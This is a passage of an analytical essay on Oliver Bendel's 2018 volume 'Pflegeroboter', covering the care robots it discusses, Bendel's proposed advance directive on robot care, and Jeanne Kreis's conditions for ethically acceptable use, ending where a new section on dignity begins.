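# Oliver Bendel's "Pflegeroboter" (2018) and the ethics of care robots

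## The book, its authors and the robots it discusses

A care robot (*Pflegeroboter* in German) supports or replaces human carers, for example by fetching medicines, lifting or washing patients, or reminding them to drink. In *Pflegeroboter*, Bendel (2018) collected fourteen chapters on these robots, written by engineers, medical and nursing researchers, and ethicists. The book, published by Springer Gabler, is almost entirely in German and free to download.

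Oliver Bendel, the editor, studied philosophy and information science in Konstanz and earned a doctorate in business informatics in St. Gallen. In 2009 he became a professor at the School of Business of the University of Applied Sciences Northwestern Switzerland. He researches information ethics and machine ethics. Information ethics concerns how people should behave when they offer or use information technology. Researchers in machine ethics ask whether machines should have moral capacities, and they design and build machines that do. Bendel had written several papers on care and therapy robots before he took on the volume.

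### From the Ladenburg meeting to the book

The book grew out of a meeting hosted by the Daimler and Benz Foundation, a German research foundation, on 12 and 13 September 2017. The meeting was one of the foundation's "Ladenburger Diskurse" (Ladenburg Discourses), where researchers and practitioners establish the state of research on a question and judge whether it merits funding, from the foundation or elsewhere. Bendel led the meeting and invited about fifteen experts from Switzerland, Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom to the Carl Benz House in Ladenburg, near Heidelberg. They included engineers such as Hans Buxbaum and Daniel Schilberg, the geriatrician Christoph Gisinger, the nursing scientists Manfred Hülsken-Giesler and Sabine Daxberger, and authors who approached the subject from ethics, among them Jeanne Kreis and Hartmut Remmers. Michael Früh came from F&P Robotics, a Zurich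 company that makes robots for nursing homes. One participant brought Pepper, a humanoid robot of a kind already used in some hospitals and nursing homes. It moved around freely during the conference until it drove into a huge screen and somebody carried it away.

Eckard Minx and Rainer Dietrich, who signed the foreword for the foundation, write that it paid for open access so that as many researchers as possible would have the material from Ladenburg. They also hoped to carry the debate beyond academia and give decision-makers in politics, administration and the media a summary of the facts. Bendel adds in his preface that the foundation never restricted the topics or raised concerns about the content.

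Four of the fourteen chapters come from engineering and industry. Their subjects include the safety of robots that work beside people without a protective fence, robots that interact socially, and F&P's experience in Swiss homes for the elderly. Three more come from medicine and nursing science, with particular attention to people with cognitive impairments. Five chapters, the largest group, deal with ethics and responsible research. They include those by Bendel, Kreis and Remmers, and the only chapter in English, in which Bernd Carsten Stahl discusses BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots. The book ends with two chapters about users, one on their hopes and fears and one on whether care robots should also offer sexual assistance.

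### The dispute over the name

The participants in Ladenburg argued over the word *Pflegeroboter*. Some said that it raises false expectations and misdescribes what robots in care settings are for. Others replied that the word was already in wide use, had the right associations and reached both lay people and experts. They agreed to put it in the title and to let each author take a position on it in their own chapter.

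Several contributors qualify the term *Pflegeroboter* (care robot). Früh and Gasser concede that the functions of current care robots "rarely" live up to the name (translated). They write that most functions are games and appointment reminders, and that some machines can carry things. Changing a dressing or drawing blood would require a robot to combine physical manipulation, safety mechanisms and perception, which is technically very demanding. Since F&P sells such robots, the concession deserves some weight. Hülsken-Giesler and Daxberger treat *Pflegeroboter* as a colloquial word for autonomous systems in care. Kreis keeps the term but narrows it. She calls a robot that cleans a nursing home's windows a "robot in care" rather than a care robot, because it does not interact with residents or staff.

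How far the technology seems to have come depends on which machines are called care robots. The field looks well established if it includes delivery machines, which hospitals have used for years, but very small if it includes only machines that touch patients.

### Five robots and two ways of sorting them

Five machines recur in the ethical chapters, and each does something different.

The Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation (Fraunhofer IPA) in Germany has developed Care-O-bot, a robot that fetches and carries, over several generations. The third generation could move among people without collisions, open doors with a three-fingered hand and serve drinks from a tray. It also recorded how much each resident drank and invited those who drank too little to have a drink. Residents could call up memory games, music or poems on its touchscreen.

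The Japanese research institute Riken built Robear, a 140-kilogram wheeled robot with the face of a friendly bear, to help nurses lift, reposition or carry patients. One of its main purposes is to protect nurses' backs. Cody, from the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States, turns and washes bedridden patients, so it is the most common example in discussions of shame and dignity.

Zora is a 58-centimetre humanoid robot that entertains residents by singing and dancing, leads fitness exercises and reminds residents to take their pills. The Belgian company ZoraBots supplies the software and SoftBank the hardware. Kreis reports that Zora is considered the most widespread humanoid robot in health care. A carer controls it from a tablet computer, sometimes from the next room, so it does not act by itself.

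Paro is a therapy robot shaped like a baby seal, and carers use it mainly with people who have dementia. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology began work on it in 1993. The robot is 57 centimetres long, weighs 2.7 kilograms and has synthetic fur over sensors for touch, sound, light and temperature. It turns its head towards people, responds to its name and squeaks or moves its flippers depending on how they handle it. Unlike Zora, it runs autonomously, and it repeats behaviour that has drawn positive reactions from patients.

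Bendel sorts robots in health care by their field of use. Surgical robots carry out steps of an operation, usually under a doctor's control. The da Vinci system, which hospitals use to remove prostates and wombs, can even out the tremor of a surgeon's hands but does not operate autonomously. Therapy robots support or carry out treatment, such as exercises or emotional stimulation. Care robots support or replace nurses and other carers. Bendel puts Care-O-bot, Cody and Robear in this group.

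Kreis leaves out surgery and sorts robots by function. Service robots fetch and carry, assistance robots help to raise and reposition people, and entertainment robots stimulate them mentally or physically. She limits her discussion to people over 65 in long-term residential care. Bendel lists Zora and Paro under therapy, but Kreis discusses them as care robots, so her verdict on "care robots" covers machines that his does not. Both authors acknowledge that their categories overlap. Care-O-bot, which has a drinks tray and memory games, fits two of Kreis's categories.

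### The staffing argument

Most authors who see a future for care robots begin with demography. Minx and Dietrich expected about 30% of Germany's population to be over 65 by 2028, and 8% to be over 80. In their account, ageing increases the need for care and also reduces the supply of nurses, as fewer young people choose the profession and older nurses leave hospitals and care homes early because of the physical and mental strain.

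Kreis gives the Swiss figures. The Federal Statistical Office projected that the number of residents aged 65 and over would grow by 80%, from 1.5 million in 2015 to 2.7 million in 2045. Demand for nursing and care staff would rise by just over 20% by 2025. Yet in the years before 2016 Switzerland had trained only 56% of the nursing staff it needed each year, and many nurses were leaving the profession. Dementia, the most common reason why old people need care, already affected an estimated 9% of those over 65 and more than 40% of those over 90.

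Hülsken-Giesler and Daxberger accept the shortage but doubt that it explains the enthusiasm for robots. They note that German policy also tries to make nursing more attractive through university training and professional chambers, and to hand parts of care to families and neighbourhoods. Drawing on Benjamin Lipp's work, they interpret the political support for care robotics as part of a wider European innovation policy that uses nursing to test robots for social settings in general. They point out that Fraunhofer advertises the fourth Care-O-bot for museums, DIY stores and airports as well as nursing homes, which they consider far removed from designing a robot around the needs of nursing.

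Hergesell, Maibaum and Meister (2020) put the objection more sharply in *Forschungsfeld Pflegerobotik* ("Care Robotics as a Field of Research"). They wrote that neither carers nor the people in their care were showing any heightened interest in robots, and that hardly any technology looked less suited to solving the acute problems of nursing in the short term. This does not refute the staffing argument, which concerns the coming decades, but it means that the argument depends on what work the robots can take over.

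### Prototypes in 2018, pilot projects in 2026

In 2018, Bendel wrote, most care robots were prototypes, and people met them mainly in test environments and at trade fairs, conferences and exhibitions. Buxbaum and his co-author Sumona Sen describe one of them, the humanoid Rhoni at their university in Krefeld. Rhoni stands 1.90 metres tall, weighs 80 kilograms and has 54 joints. Its builders wanted it to help people get up and dress, but it broke down often, overwhelmed trained operators, could not avoid unfamiliar obstacles while walking and was in constant danger of falling over. Buxbaum and Sen concluded that the humanoid design was unusable for care with the technology of the time.

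Transport robots were further along. Hülsken-Giesler and Daxberger cite a 2009 evaluation in which a hospital courier robot delivered more than 90% of medicines successfully, though more slowly than the usual methods. They found hardly any systems for hands-on care. This had not changed by 2020, when Hergesell and colleagues saw no prospect of a market-ready, integrated care robot and named Paro as apparently the only flagship project.

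The gap between robots that carry things and robots that care for patients persists in 2026. Carers spend about 15% of their working time on logistics, according to idw's *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026) ("A Robot Colleague for the Ward"), a press release about a joint project of the company Pi4_robotics, Fraunhofer IPA and the Berlin university hospital Charité. The partners are adding a gripper arm, sensors and new software to Workerbot9, a service robot already in series production. The finished machine is meant to open doors, cupboards and drawers, check with its cameras whether a patient's room is short of gloves or dressings, and refill the stock from the ward's store. In quiet periods it is meant to inform and entertain patients. The partners are combining these tasks for economic reasons, since robots now in use mostly do a single job, such as moving samples that staff must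 load and unload, and often stand idle, which is one reason why only a few work permanently in hospitals.

If robots took over all of that logistical work, each carer would have about 18% more time for everything else (15 divided by 85), a little less than the 20% growth in demand that Kreis reported for Switzerland. This is a rough upper limit and mixes figures from different countries and years, but it suggests that robots could help a good deal just by fetching and carrying.

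Other German projects are at a similar stage. The local newspaper reported in *Ludwigsburger Forscher entwickelt Roboter für Pflege in Krankenhäusern* (2026) ("Ludwigsburg Researcher Develops Robot for Hospital Nursing") that a researcher from Ludwigsburg is helping to develop a voice-controlled "Cobot", which is meant to bring materials to nurses and save them walking. *Nachts übernehmen Roboter* (2026) ("At Night the Robots Take Over") reports that at a trade meeting in Düsseldorf that autumn, one manufacturer proposed that people and robots work together by day and robots work alone at night, because employers can hardly find nursing staff for night shifts and holidays. It adds that robot projects in hospitals often take years.

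Machines that handle the body remain further off. Reinboth (2026), in *Pflegeroboter werden uns entmenschlichen* ("Care Robots Will Dehumanise Us"), still describes the robots for care tasks as prototypes. One of the newest, the Japanese AIREC, is meant to change nappies, a much harder task than any Care-O-bot attempted. Alexander König, a professor of robotics at the Technical University of Munich, told the broadcaster ntv that he does not expect the big breakthrough for humanoid robots before 2036 (*In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht*, "In Future It May Be", 2026). This is one expert's forecast, but he works in the field and has little reason to understate its prospects.

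Demand is uncertain too. The GKV-Spitzenverband, the national association of Germany's statutory health insurers, carried out the first nationwide survey on digital technology among people who run or shape long-term care. It summed up the result in the headline *Pflege-Monitoring ja, Roboter nein* (2026), or "Care Monitoring Yes, Robots No". Because the respondents were managers and decision-makers, the survey does not show what patients would choose. The ethical chapters of the 2018 volume begin to diverge over patients' choices.

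Bendel holds that people should decide for themselves, while they can still judge, whether robots may care for them later, and proposes recording the decision in an advance directive. Kreis considers care robots acceptable under certain conditions, for example that patients know who can hear them through the robot. Remmers would keep robots out of the core of care, because they should not replace the relationship between carer and patient.

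## Bendel's position: people should decide in advance about robot care

At the end of his chapter in *Pflegeroboter*, Bendel argues that people should decide in advance about robot care. He wants them to learn about the opportunities, risks and costs of robots first, and then choose according to their own values. Earlier in the chapter, he briefly answers a series of moral questions about surgical, therapy and care robots. He calls his answers provisional and admits that there are no agreed solutions yet.

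### Questions for each type of robot

Bendel takes his questions from the branches of applied ethics, which he calls *Bereichsethiken*. Medical ethics deals with how people ought to treat illness and promote health, technology ethics with the use of technology, and business ethics with the conduct of companies, employees and consumers. He puts information ethics at the centre because computers and robots are spreading into all the other fields. He concedes that few questions belong to a single branch. A patient's autonomy, for instance, is a traditional topic in medical ethics, but it also falls under information ethics once a robot records the patient.

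Bendel asks of both therapy robots and care robots who is responsible when the machine makes a mistake, what happens to the data it collects, and whether it competes with staff. For therapy robots, he also asks whether using them means treating patients inappropriately, like children or animals. For care robots, he adds the question of shame.

This method keeps the discussion close to real machines, but a list of questions does not settle which concerns matter more. For example, a camera that helps a robot lift a patient safely may also film the patient undressed. Bendel leaves it to the person concerned to weigh safety against privacy, which is why the advance directive is so important to his position.

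### Responsibility, jobs and illusory worlds

Responsibility is easiest to settle for surgical robots, because most of them are tools operated by a doctor. If a machine carries out a step autonomously, Bendel would also hold the hospital and the manufacturer or developer responsible. For therapy robots, he assigns responsibility and liability to the manufacturer together with the home or clinic. He expects manufacturers to reply that the effects are good overall and that others must put up with individual cases of harm. Care robots can also injure people. Robear and a carer move patients together, which rules out most injuries, but a technical fault or human error can still cause one. Bendel therefore counts the carer among those responsible, and asks for careful training and for technical support on site or nearby.

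In *Pflegeroboter aus ethischer Sicht* ("Care Robots from an Ethical Perspective"), Bendel (2019) did not count the robot itself among the responsible parties because, although it can carry out a task, blame and punishment have no effect on it. Civil law might one day treat it as an "electronic person", a legal construct comparable to a company, and people could then perhaps sue it, but only a human can go to prison. Among humans, he wrote, responsibility depends on the case. A manufacturer is responsible for a programming error and may in turn hold its managers and developers to account, while a patient of sound mind who hits a robot and gets hurt is responsible for the injury.

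These are sensible starting points, but they help less when nobody notices the error. Kreis asks in her chapter who is responsible if a robot falsifies the record of how much residents drink. The carer who relied on the record may have done nothing wrong, and the fault may go unnoticed until a resident is dehydrated.

Bendel argues that transport and gripping robots can partly replace people, whereas robots that work in tandem with a carer hardly displace anyone. Therapists and psychologists face competition in some areas, and he advises them to learn what the robots are good for and to resist their use when the reasons are purely economic. In 2019 he added that carers may visit patients less often as robots become more available and mature. He also sees a possible benefit in robots that follow rules or monitor compliance with them, since overworked carers sometimes assault old people.

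Bendel criticizes therapy robots most sharply. Paro's appearance and its ability to learn suggest that it responds like an animal. He writes that such robots exploit patients' impaired abilities in order to build illusory worlds that keep the patients content or quiet, and to produce and steer their emotions. He observes that people of sound mind sometimes recoil from Paro. But he does not conclude that care homes should give up therapy robots. He notes that staff in many homes never leave patients alone with one, and that people can refuse such treatment in advance.

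### Data and shame

Bendel (2014) had already warned that medical robots could spy on people at home and in hospitals. His concern is informational autonomy, a person's control over the data that others collect about them. Heise's online article *The Spy who Loved and Nursed Me* gives examples of this control, including deciding whether personal data are created and who receives them, and being able to view, change or delete them. In the 2018 chapter, Bendel writes that care robots can usually gather more data than therapy robots because they often move around more and have more sensors.

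Face recognition helps a robot give the right medicine to the right person. But the same technology can estimate age, sex and emotions, and Bendel expected in 2019 that patients who know this might withdraw. He named insurers as interested in such information, along with the media when patients are prominent.

Kreis writes that a suitably programmed robot in a nursing home could record who comes and goes, what people say and even what they cook. She asks how homes can stop personal data from reaching third parties such as manufacturers and health insurers. She also asks whether privacy is possible under permanent monitoring, and whether better care could justify such monitoring. She leaves these questions open and considers them partly a matter for lawyers. A patient's advance consent would not settle them, because the robot also records visitors, other residents and carers, who have not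 consented.

Many people find it embarrassing when another person washes them intimately, and a robot may spare them that. Bendel notes that the robot could also cause embarrassment. Patients may believe that it watches and understands them, although it understands nothing. They may also realise that it collects personal data and that someone could be looking through its cameras, for safety reasons or abusively. An explanation might correct the mistaken belief that the robot understands them, but shame about the cameras may be justified, and then the home has to change the robot or how it uses it.

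The evidence that robots reduce shame is thin. Bendel speaks of first indications, citing a research project by Christine Fahlberg and David Wenger (2015) and Fahlberg's master's thesis (2017). Both are student work from the School of Business where he teaches. The thesis, according to its subtitle, lists use cases for the nursing sector, so it is weak evidence of how patients feel when a robot washes them.

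Later research is only indirectly relevant to this point. In an online experiment that Bendel summarises in his *Abstracts*, a web page on his papers, he and three colleagues showed people pictures of robots. The more human-like a robot looked, the creepier and less trustworthy participants found it. If patients react the same way to real robots, a washing robot should look like a machine, but rating a picture is very different from lying undressed in front of a robot.

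### The supplementary advance directive

In an advance directive, people state how others should treat them once they can no longer decide for themselves. In March 2017, Bendel published a supplement to such directives that covers surgical, therapy and care robots. He called it a first proposal and wanted to develop it further with feedback.

The part on therapy robots states that they can have positive effects on patients and gives Paro as an example. It then offers a declaration that applies if the signatory is incapable of judgement: "I refuse therapy with the help of a therapy robot" (translated). Those who tick "yes" can make exceptions for several listed cases. The part on care robots describes a partly autonomous machine, such as Robear, that moves patients to another bed, raises them up and performs other tasks together with a carer. Signatories can again refuse it and make exceptions.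 For surgical robots, Bendel thinks mainly of operations that patients cannot decide on at the time, such as those in emergencies.

Because "yes" means refusal, the form is better suited to refusing robots than to requesting them. Someone who would rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger can leave robots permitted, but that is not a request for one.

The form's legal force is also uncertain. Germany has had a law on advance directives since September 2009, according to *Advance Decisions*, an overview by the German Reference Centre for Ethics in the Life Sciences (DRZE). A valid directive binds others in decisions on medical treatment at any stage of illness. Lifting and washing are care rather than medical treatment, so the law does not obviously cover them.

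Bendel acknowledges that robots change quickly and that a directive may soon be out of date. German law does not require people to update their directives at regular intervals. A refusal that someone signed in 2017 with Robear in mind could therefore apply decades later to a very different machine.

### The patient who reaches for Paro

In a footnote, Bendel reports an objection he met when presenting the form at events. A woman might refuse Paro in writing and, years later, have dementia and live in a home that uses the robot. If she keeps stretching out her arms for it and obviously wants to hold and stroke it, the staff have to decide whether to give it to her.

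Bendel leans towards following the document. He replies that her present well-being matters a great deal, but so does the basic freedom to decide about oneself for as long as possible. He adds that carers cannot satisfy every wish anyway, for example if the consequences would be immoral, unlawful or unaffordable. That comparison gives his position little support, because stroking Paro is harmless and lawful, and the home already owns the robot. His answer therefore depends on how much authority the earlier decision has.

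The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of that authority in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in enjoying what one does, from critical interests, which concern what makes one's life as a whole good. Autonomy, in his view, protects the capacity to shape a life according to one's own character and convictions. People with severe dementia have lost this capacity, so their present wishes do not override their earlier decisions. He applied this even to Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease who was very happy. If she had earlier signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, respect for her autonomy would be a reason to follow it.

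The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people do not live by a plan for their whole life, and that those who sign a directive know little about what dementia will be like for them. Once they have it, they can no longer reconsider the directive based on what they learn. She gave more weight to what patients experience now, and thought the law should protect contented patients like Margo from their earlier instructions.

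The Paro example is much less grave than Margo's, and staff can take the seal away if it upsets the woman, so it is easier to side with Dresser here. Dworkin's argument is still strong if her refusal expressed a conviction, for instance that nobody should deceive her with a pretend animal, whatever her condition, but it is weak if she just found robots silly. That was a preference about experiences, and her experience has changed. Bendel's tick boxes do not record this difference. A line for reasons would probably help staff more than a longer list of exceptions.

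Fear can also distort such a decision. In *Patientenverfügungen zwischen Antizipation, Selbstbestimmung und Selbstdiskriminierung* ("Advance Directives between Anticipation, Self-Determination and Self-Discrimination"), Bobbert accepts that directives can serve self-determination and relieve relatives. But she warns that people may misjudge illnesses and disabilities they fear, and even discriminate against their future selves. Some healthy people may reject Paro because they associate it with a condition they dread.

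German law leaves some room for the patient's present wishes, because people can revoke a directive informally at any time, even when their capacity to decide is limited. It is debatable whether outstretched arms amount to a revocation, but they give the staff and the patient's representative good reason to reconsider the question.

Bendel concedes in another footnote that operational and economic needs may prevent a home from carrying out a person's will in individual cases. This damages his position more than the Paro example does. If a home with too few night staff may use a lifting robot on someone who refused one, the directive fails in the situation that creates the demand for robots. It would also be odd if a staffing gap could override the directive but the patient's own obvious wish could not. Bendel accepts that a directive will not always benefit the person who wrote it, but he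 defends directives because people are at least making judgments about themselves, freely and with reason.

### Sexual assistance by robots

In the last chapter of the volume, Nicola Döring of Ilmenau University of Technology extends self-determination to sexuality. She argues that sexual well-being affects health and is a human right, which includes both protection from violence and the freedom to live out one's sexuality. Many people who need care cannot exercise this freedom without help, and in Germany human sexual assistants are scarce and charge 100 to 150 euros an hour. Döring therefore wants researchers to develop and test sex robots and dolls, specialised devices, and care robots that can hand over, hold and clean a sex toy, all alongside professional counselling. Such a care robot would spare people from asking relatives or nurses. She warns against turning the right into a duty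 and wants the sensitive data protected. Her argument is convincing for people with physical disabilities who can say what they want. For people with dementia, it has the same problem as the Paro example, but the stakes are higher because a mistake about consent could do serious harm.

### Machine ethics, and why Bendel excludes theology

Bendel assigns two questions to machine ethics and leaves both open. One is whether a care robot should only obey fixed rules or also estimate and weigh the consequences of its actions. The other is whether it should be able to refuse a task under certain conditions. A refusal can protect or restrict a patient's autonomy. For example, a robot respects a patient's will if it stops washing her when she resists, but overrides it if it refuses to bring her a glass of wine.

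In his handbook entry *Pflegeroboter aus Sicht der Maschinenethik* ("Care Robots from the Perspective of Machine Ethics"), Bendel (2018) treats care robots that touch patients as the important case for machine ethics. He writes that surgical robots raise hardly any questions for the field, since doctors control most of them remotely, and that therapy robots usually have very limited abilities. He wants researchers to clarify how far a care robot that touches patients may follow patients' wishes, especially in matters of life and death.

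In the chapter, Bendel sets aside the questions of whether care robots may give some patients priority over others or switch off life support on their own. He considers these questions too distant and thinks that mixing science fiction with reality would cause needless fear.

He also excludes moral theology. He says moral philosophers think without fixed premises or can at least criticise the ones they have, while theologians start from a fixed canon of ancient ideas. He wants ethics to produce results that hold for everyone, so he allows no religious elements in its premises or methods, though philosophers may consider patients' religious needs. He complains that theologians and subject specialists dominate ethics committees, and would like philosophers to lead them instead.

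This exclusion goes further than his position requires. He wants people to decide about robots according to their own values, which for some people are religious. A theologian's argument also doesn't have to rest on faith. Bobbert is a professor of moral theology, but her warning about the fear of disability doesn't depend on a religious premise.

### What changed after 2018

In February 2019 Bendel spoke at an expert meeting on care robots in the Bundestag, the German parliament. *Robotik in der Pflege* ("Robotics in Care"; Graf, Hülsken-Giesler and colleagues, 2019) documents the meeting for the parliament's technology assessment office. Bendel told the members that well-designed robots tend to strengthen the personal autonomy of people in care but weaken their informational autonomy. A month earlier he had illustrated the gain in personal autonomy by saying that patients can send a robot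 on errands again and again, which would be too much for carers and relatives. He thought carers could lose both kinds of autonomy, because robots could make their work less varied and monitor them.

He now presented the advance directive as one option for patients. Above all, he wanted contracts and laws that strengthen and protect the rights of those affected. Ethical guidelines in care homes could also help if they were well founded and binding. This is the most important change in his position, and it addresses a weakness of the directive. A signed directive helps only the person who signed it, and only if the home has an alternative to the robot. Legislators can require homes to offer an alternative and can also protect visitors and staff. Peter Tackenberg of the German nurses' association DBfK went further at the same meeting and demanded a moratorium on robots in personal care services.

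Bendel also came closer to addressing the questions he had set aside. His list of questions for machine ethics now included what a robot should do when several people need care, and how it should react if a patient wants it to injure or kill them.

In 2021 Bendel edited *Soziale Roboter* ("Social Robots"), a volume on machines made to interact with people or animals, of which care robots are only one kind. In 2019 he had written that talking to a care robot was in some ways like talking to a wall. For a 2025 study, he and three colleagues stressed 98 people with a psychological test. Some then made scripted small talk online with a simulated Nao, the small humanoid on which Zora is based, others heard it tell a neutral story, and a control group did neither. Both the small talk and the story reduced stress, and the small talk tended to work better. People with chronic stress benefited less,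 which is a reason for caution about care homes, where many residents have been ill for years. Another recent paper discusses small robots that people with disabilities wear on their clothes or around their necks. Bendel thinks they can provide care and information anywhere, but again points to the risks for privacy and intimacy.

His view of the technology has also changed. In 2018 he expected that care robots would have to be specialised or very complex because care involves so many different tasks. In *The Universal Robot of the 21st Century* (2025) he says an all-purpose robot will probably reach the mass market in the foreseeable future, largely because of the language models behind today's chatbots. König, however, forecasts no breakthrough for humanoid robots before 2036. If an all-purpose robot arrives, the 2017 form will need a new structure, because one machine could bring patients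 drinks, comfort them, lift them and wash them. People would then have to state which of these tasks they refuse instead of which type of robot.

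## Kreis's position: care robots are acceptable under conditions

Bendel's advance directive settles whether a home may use a robot on someone who can no longer decide, while Jeanne Kreis asks how the home should use it. In chapter 12 of Bendel's volume, she argues that a care robot's legitimacy depends on how long, how often and in what way people use it, and on whether they accept it. She regards robots as tools that can increase the well-being of everyone involved, and that must do so to be ethically legitimate. This test is demanding because even a harmless robot fails it if it does no good.

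Kreis studied philosophy and German in Bern and Berlin and trained as a grammar-school teacher. When the book appeared, she was working for Swisstransplant, the Swiss foundation for organ donation. Her chapter does not cover how companies develop, produce and scrap robots. She spends most of it on four objections, and her conditions come from her replies to them.

### Contact, and the time a robot saves

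Amanda and Noel Sharkey argued in *Granny and the Robots* (2010) that care robots cut old people off from the people around them. Kreis illustrates this with Care-O-bot. When it brings a resident a drink, she gets her fluids but no conversation. The games and poems on its screen keep her busy but encourage her to withdraw. People in nursing homes can't easily look for company elsewhere, because they are less mobile and their social life centres on carers and other residents.

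Kreis replies that carers' interests count too, and that a carer who no longer fetches drinks has more time to talk. But she takes seriously a further objection from Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). The Sparrows expected homes to use the saved time to cut costs, by giving each carer more residents or employing fewer carers. Kreis therefore requires that the time go into more frequent and deeper contact with the same number of residents.

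An invented example shows how much this matters. A carer with a 480-minute shift looks after 12 residents, spends 5 minutes per resident fetching things and divides the remaining time equally among them.

| Invented situation | Residents | Carer's minutes spent fetching | Minutes left per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 12 | 60 | 35 |
| Robot fetches | 12 | 0 | 40 |
| Robot fetches, home assigns more residents | 15 | 0 | 32 |
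| No robot, home assigns more residents | 15 | 75 | 27 |

With the robot, each resident gains five minutes. If the home then assigns 15 residents to the carer, each gets three minutes less than before the robot arrived. The home could add one resident without anyone losing time, since each of the 13 would still get almost 37 minutes. Kreis's condition rules out even that, because she wants robots to lengthen the time people spend together.

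The last row raises a problem for Kreis's condition. She introduces care robots as a possible response to the growing number of old people, which only works if each carer can look after more of them. If the additional residents are coming anyway and the home can't hire anyone, the fair comparison is between 32 minutes with a robot and 27 without one. Her condition would then rule out the arrangement that is better for the residents. It makes sense where a home could hire staff and buys a robot to avoid doing so, but it needs an exception for homes that have tried to recruit and failed.

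The example also assumes that the carer gives residents no company while fetching. In *Robotics for Good Care* (2020), the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, cites the Sharkeys' view that supposedly dull and dirty tasks such as cleaning, lifting and carrying build trust between carers and patients. If the carer chats with residents throughout the fetching, each of them already has 40 minutes of company, and the robot adds none. The Council also warns that staff may have to take on additional tasks elsewhere instead of having more time for each patient.

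In a survey by the German academy of engineering sciences and the Körber Foundation, 80.8% of Germans surveyed expected care robots to mean less human attention for patients, and almost 53% feared that only wealthy people would be able to afford human care. Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pflege* (2019) records that the Council's chair, Peter Dabrock, cited these figures at its annual meeting.

The manufacturer in *Nachts übernehmen Roboter* wants robots for night shifts that employers can hardly fill. A robot that replaces a carer whom nobody could hire doesn't free anyone's time, so there is no freed time to distribute under Kreis's condition. Residents lose little if the robot moves laundry while they sleep, but they lose a great deal if only the robot comes when someone wakes up frightened. At the same meeting in Düsseldorf, the doctor and hospital manager Jochen A. Werner proposed that machines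 do the walking and people provide the attention, which means a home still needs carers at night.

### Greta and the nurse in the next room

Kreis's second problem arises when a robot's operator is out of sight. She imagines Greta, an old woman with dementia, sitting with the robot Zora. A nurse in the next room uses the robot to ask Greta how she is, whether she takes her tablets and whether she drinks enough. Greta thinks she is chatting only with Zora, but the nurse is a hidden addressee who hears her answers.

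Early experience with Zora suggests why a home might like this arrangement. Kreis cites a magazine report that residents told the robot personal stories and troubles they might not have told a carer directly. She thinks homes are unlikely to use robots to obtain secrets on purpose. But even when the intentions are good, the nurse learns things Greta has not chosen to tell her.

Kreis requires that Greta be clearly able to recognise the nurse's presence, for example because the nurse sits down at the table with her and Zora. This condition is easy to understand and fairly easy to check, but it has a drawback that Kreis does not discuss. If residents confide in Zora because no carer seems to be there, some will stop when a carer joins them. Seeing the nurse also shows Greta who is listening, but does not guarantee that she understands who is speaking. She may watch the nurse type on a tablet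 and still believe that Zora thought of the questions.

Kreis writes that Paro doesn't have this problem because it runs autonomously. That is true of Paro, a robotic seal that only squeaks, but a robot that holds conversations on its own would still have hidden addressees if it stored the conversations and staff or the manufacturer listened to them later.

### Nozick's machine and the cinema

Kreis uses a thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick to explain what is wrong with deceiving Greta. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give people a happy life in virtual reality, with only the experiences they wanted. He thought very few people would exchange their own life for it. If he is right, people care about contact with reality as well as how their life feels. Kreis concludes that the deception is unacceptable even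 if Greta enjoys the conversation enormously.

The Sparrows draw a much broader conclusion. In the passage Kreis quotes, they argue that if robots make people happier only by deceiving them about what robots are, the robots do not really improve those people's well-being and may even harm them. They call the wish to put robots into caring roles foolish and, worse, immoral.

Kreis finds this too sweeping. People put on virtual-reality headsets or go to a 4D cinema, enjoy a fictional world for a while and then return to their ordinary lives. She argues that time with a robot is similar, because nobody has to leave reality for good, but homes must limit it to regulated periods. Within those limits, a stimulating conversation with a robot can be a welcome change, even if it involves a brief deception.

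She is right that an hour with Zora is very different from a lifetime in Nozick's machine. But the comparison with the cinema leaves out consent. People in a cinema know that they are watching a film, have chosen to see it and can leave. Greta may not know what Zora is, and someone else probably put it on the table. Even the people in Nozick's thought experiment have a choice that Greta never had, since they know what the machine is before they decide whether to enter. A time limit reduces how much of Greta's life rests on an illusion, but she still has not agreed to the illusion.

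The comparison does hold for residents who know that Zora is a machine and enjoy the show. It might also hold for someone who agreed to such sessions before developing dementia, since that would be a little like buying a ticket in advance. Bendel's directive would then have to let people request robots, and this would raise the same doubts about how far an earlier decision binds a later self.

Kreis does not always rely on the time limit. She writes that the problem of hidden addressees remains even when sessions are short, and she solves it by making the nurse visible. If brevity cannot excuse a deception about who is listening, it is hard to see why it should excuse one about what the robot is.

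### Paro as a go-between

Paro raises the question of deception in another form, because its makers imitated a real animal. Robert Sparrow objected in 2002 that such robots encourage people to deceive themselves. Kreis leaves open whether people with dementia take the robot seal for a living being and concentrates on its simulated feelings. Children who play with a stuffed animal make up its feelings themselves, she writes, whereas Paro presents artificial expressions as real ones. People want someone to care for them, so merely feeling cared for is not enough.

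Kreis therefore accepts Paro only as a go-between. A carer or relative must be there, notice the feelings the robot awakens and respond to them. For example, an old man strokes the seal and starts talking about the dog he had as a child. The carer listens, asks about the dog and can bring it up again the next day while helping him dress. His affection then reaches a person who can return it, whereas if staff left him alone with Paro, it would go to a machine that feels nothing.

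This is a good account of how Paro can be useful, and the German Ethics Council reached a similar view two years later. It wrote that companion robots can reduce stress and loneliness but must be part of direct communication between people. It also saw a danger in strong attachment, because a patient who projects intense feelings onto a robot may be disappointed or, at worst, have a depressive episode if the robot breaks down or needs replacing. A carer who is present could notice such an attachment early.

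However, company does not remove the deception. The old man may still believe that the seal is alive even with somebody beside him, although a person is then also there to receive his feelings. Kreis's condition therefore addresses the worry about loneliness better than the worry about deception, unless the carer is also prepared to tell him what Paro is.

Requiring someone to stay with the resident also conflicts with her reply about contact, in which she described a resident spending a suitable amount of time with an entertainment robot while the carer looks after others. A home can reconcile the two by leaving residents alone only with machines that do not simulate feelings, such as a screen with memory games, or by asking relatives to sit with Paro. Paro and Zora would then save staff hardly any time, so a home would have to buy them because they do residents good, which is the reason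 Kreis thinks should count.

### Dignity, and who chooses the shirt

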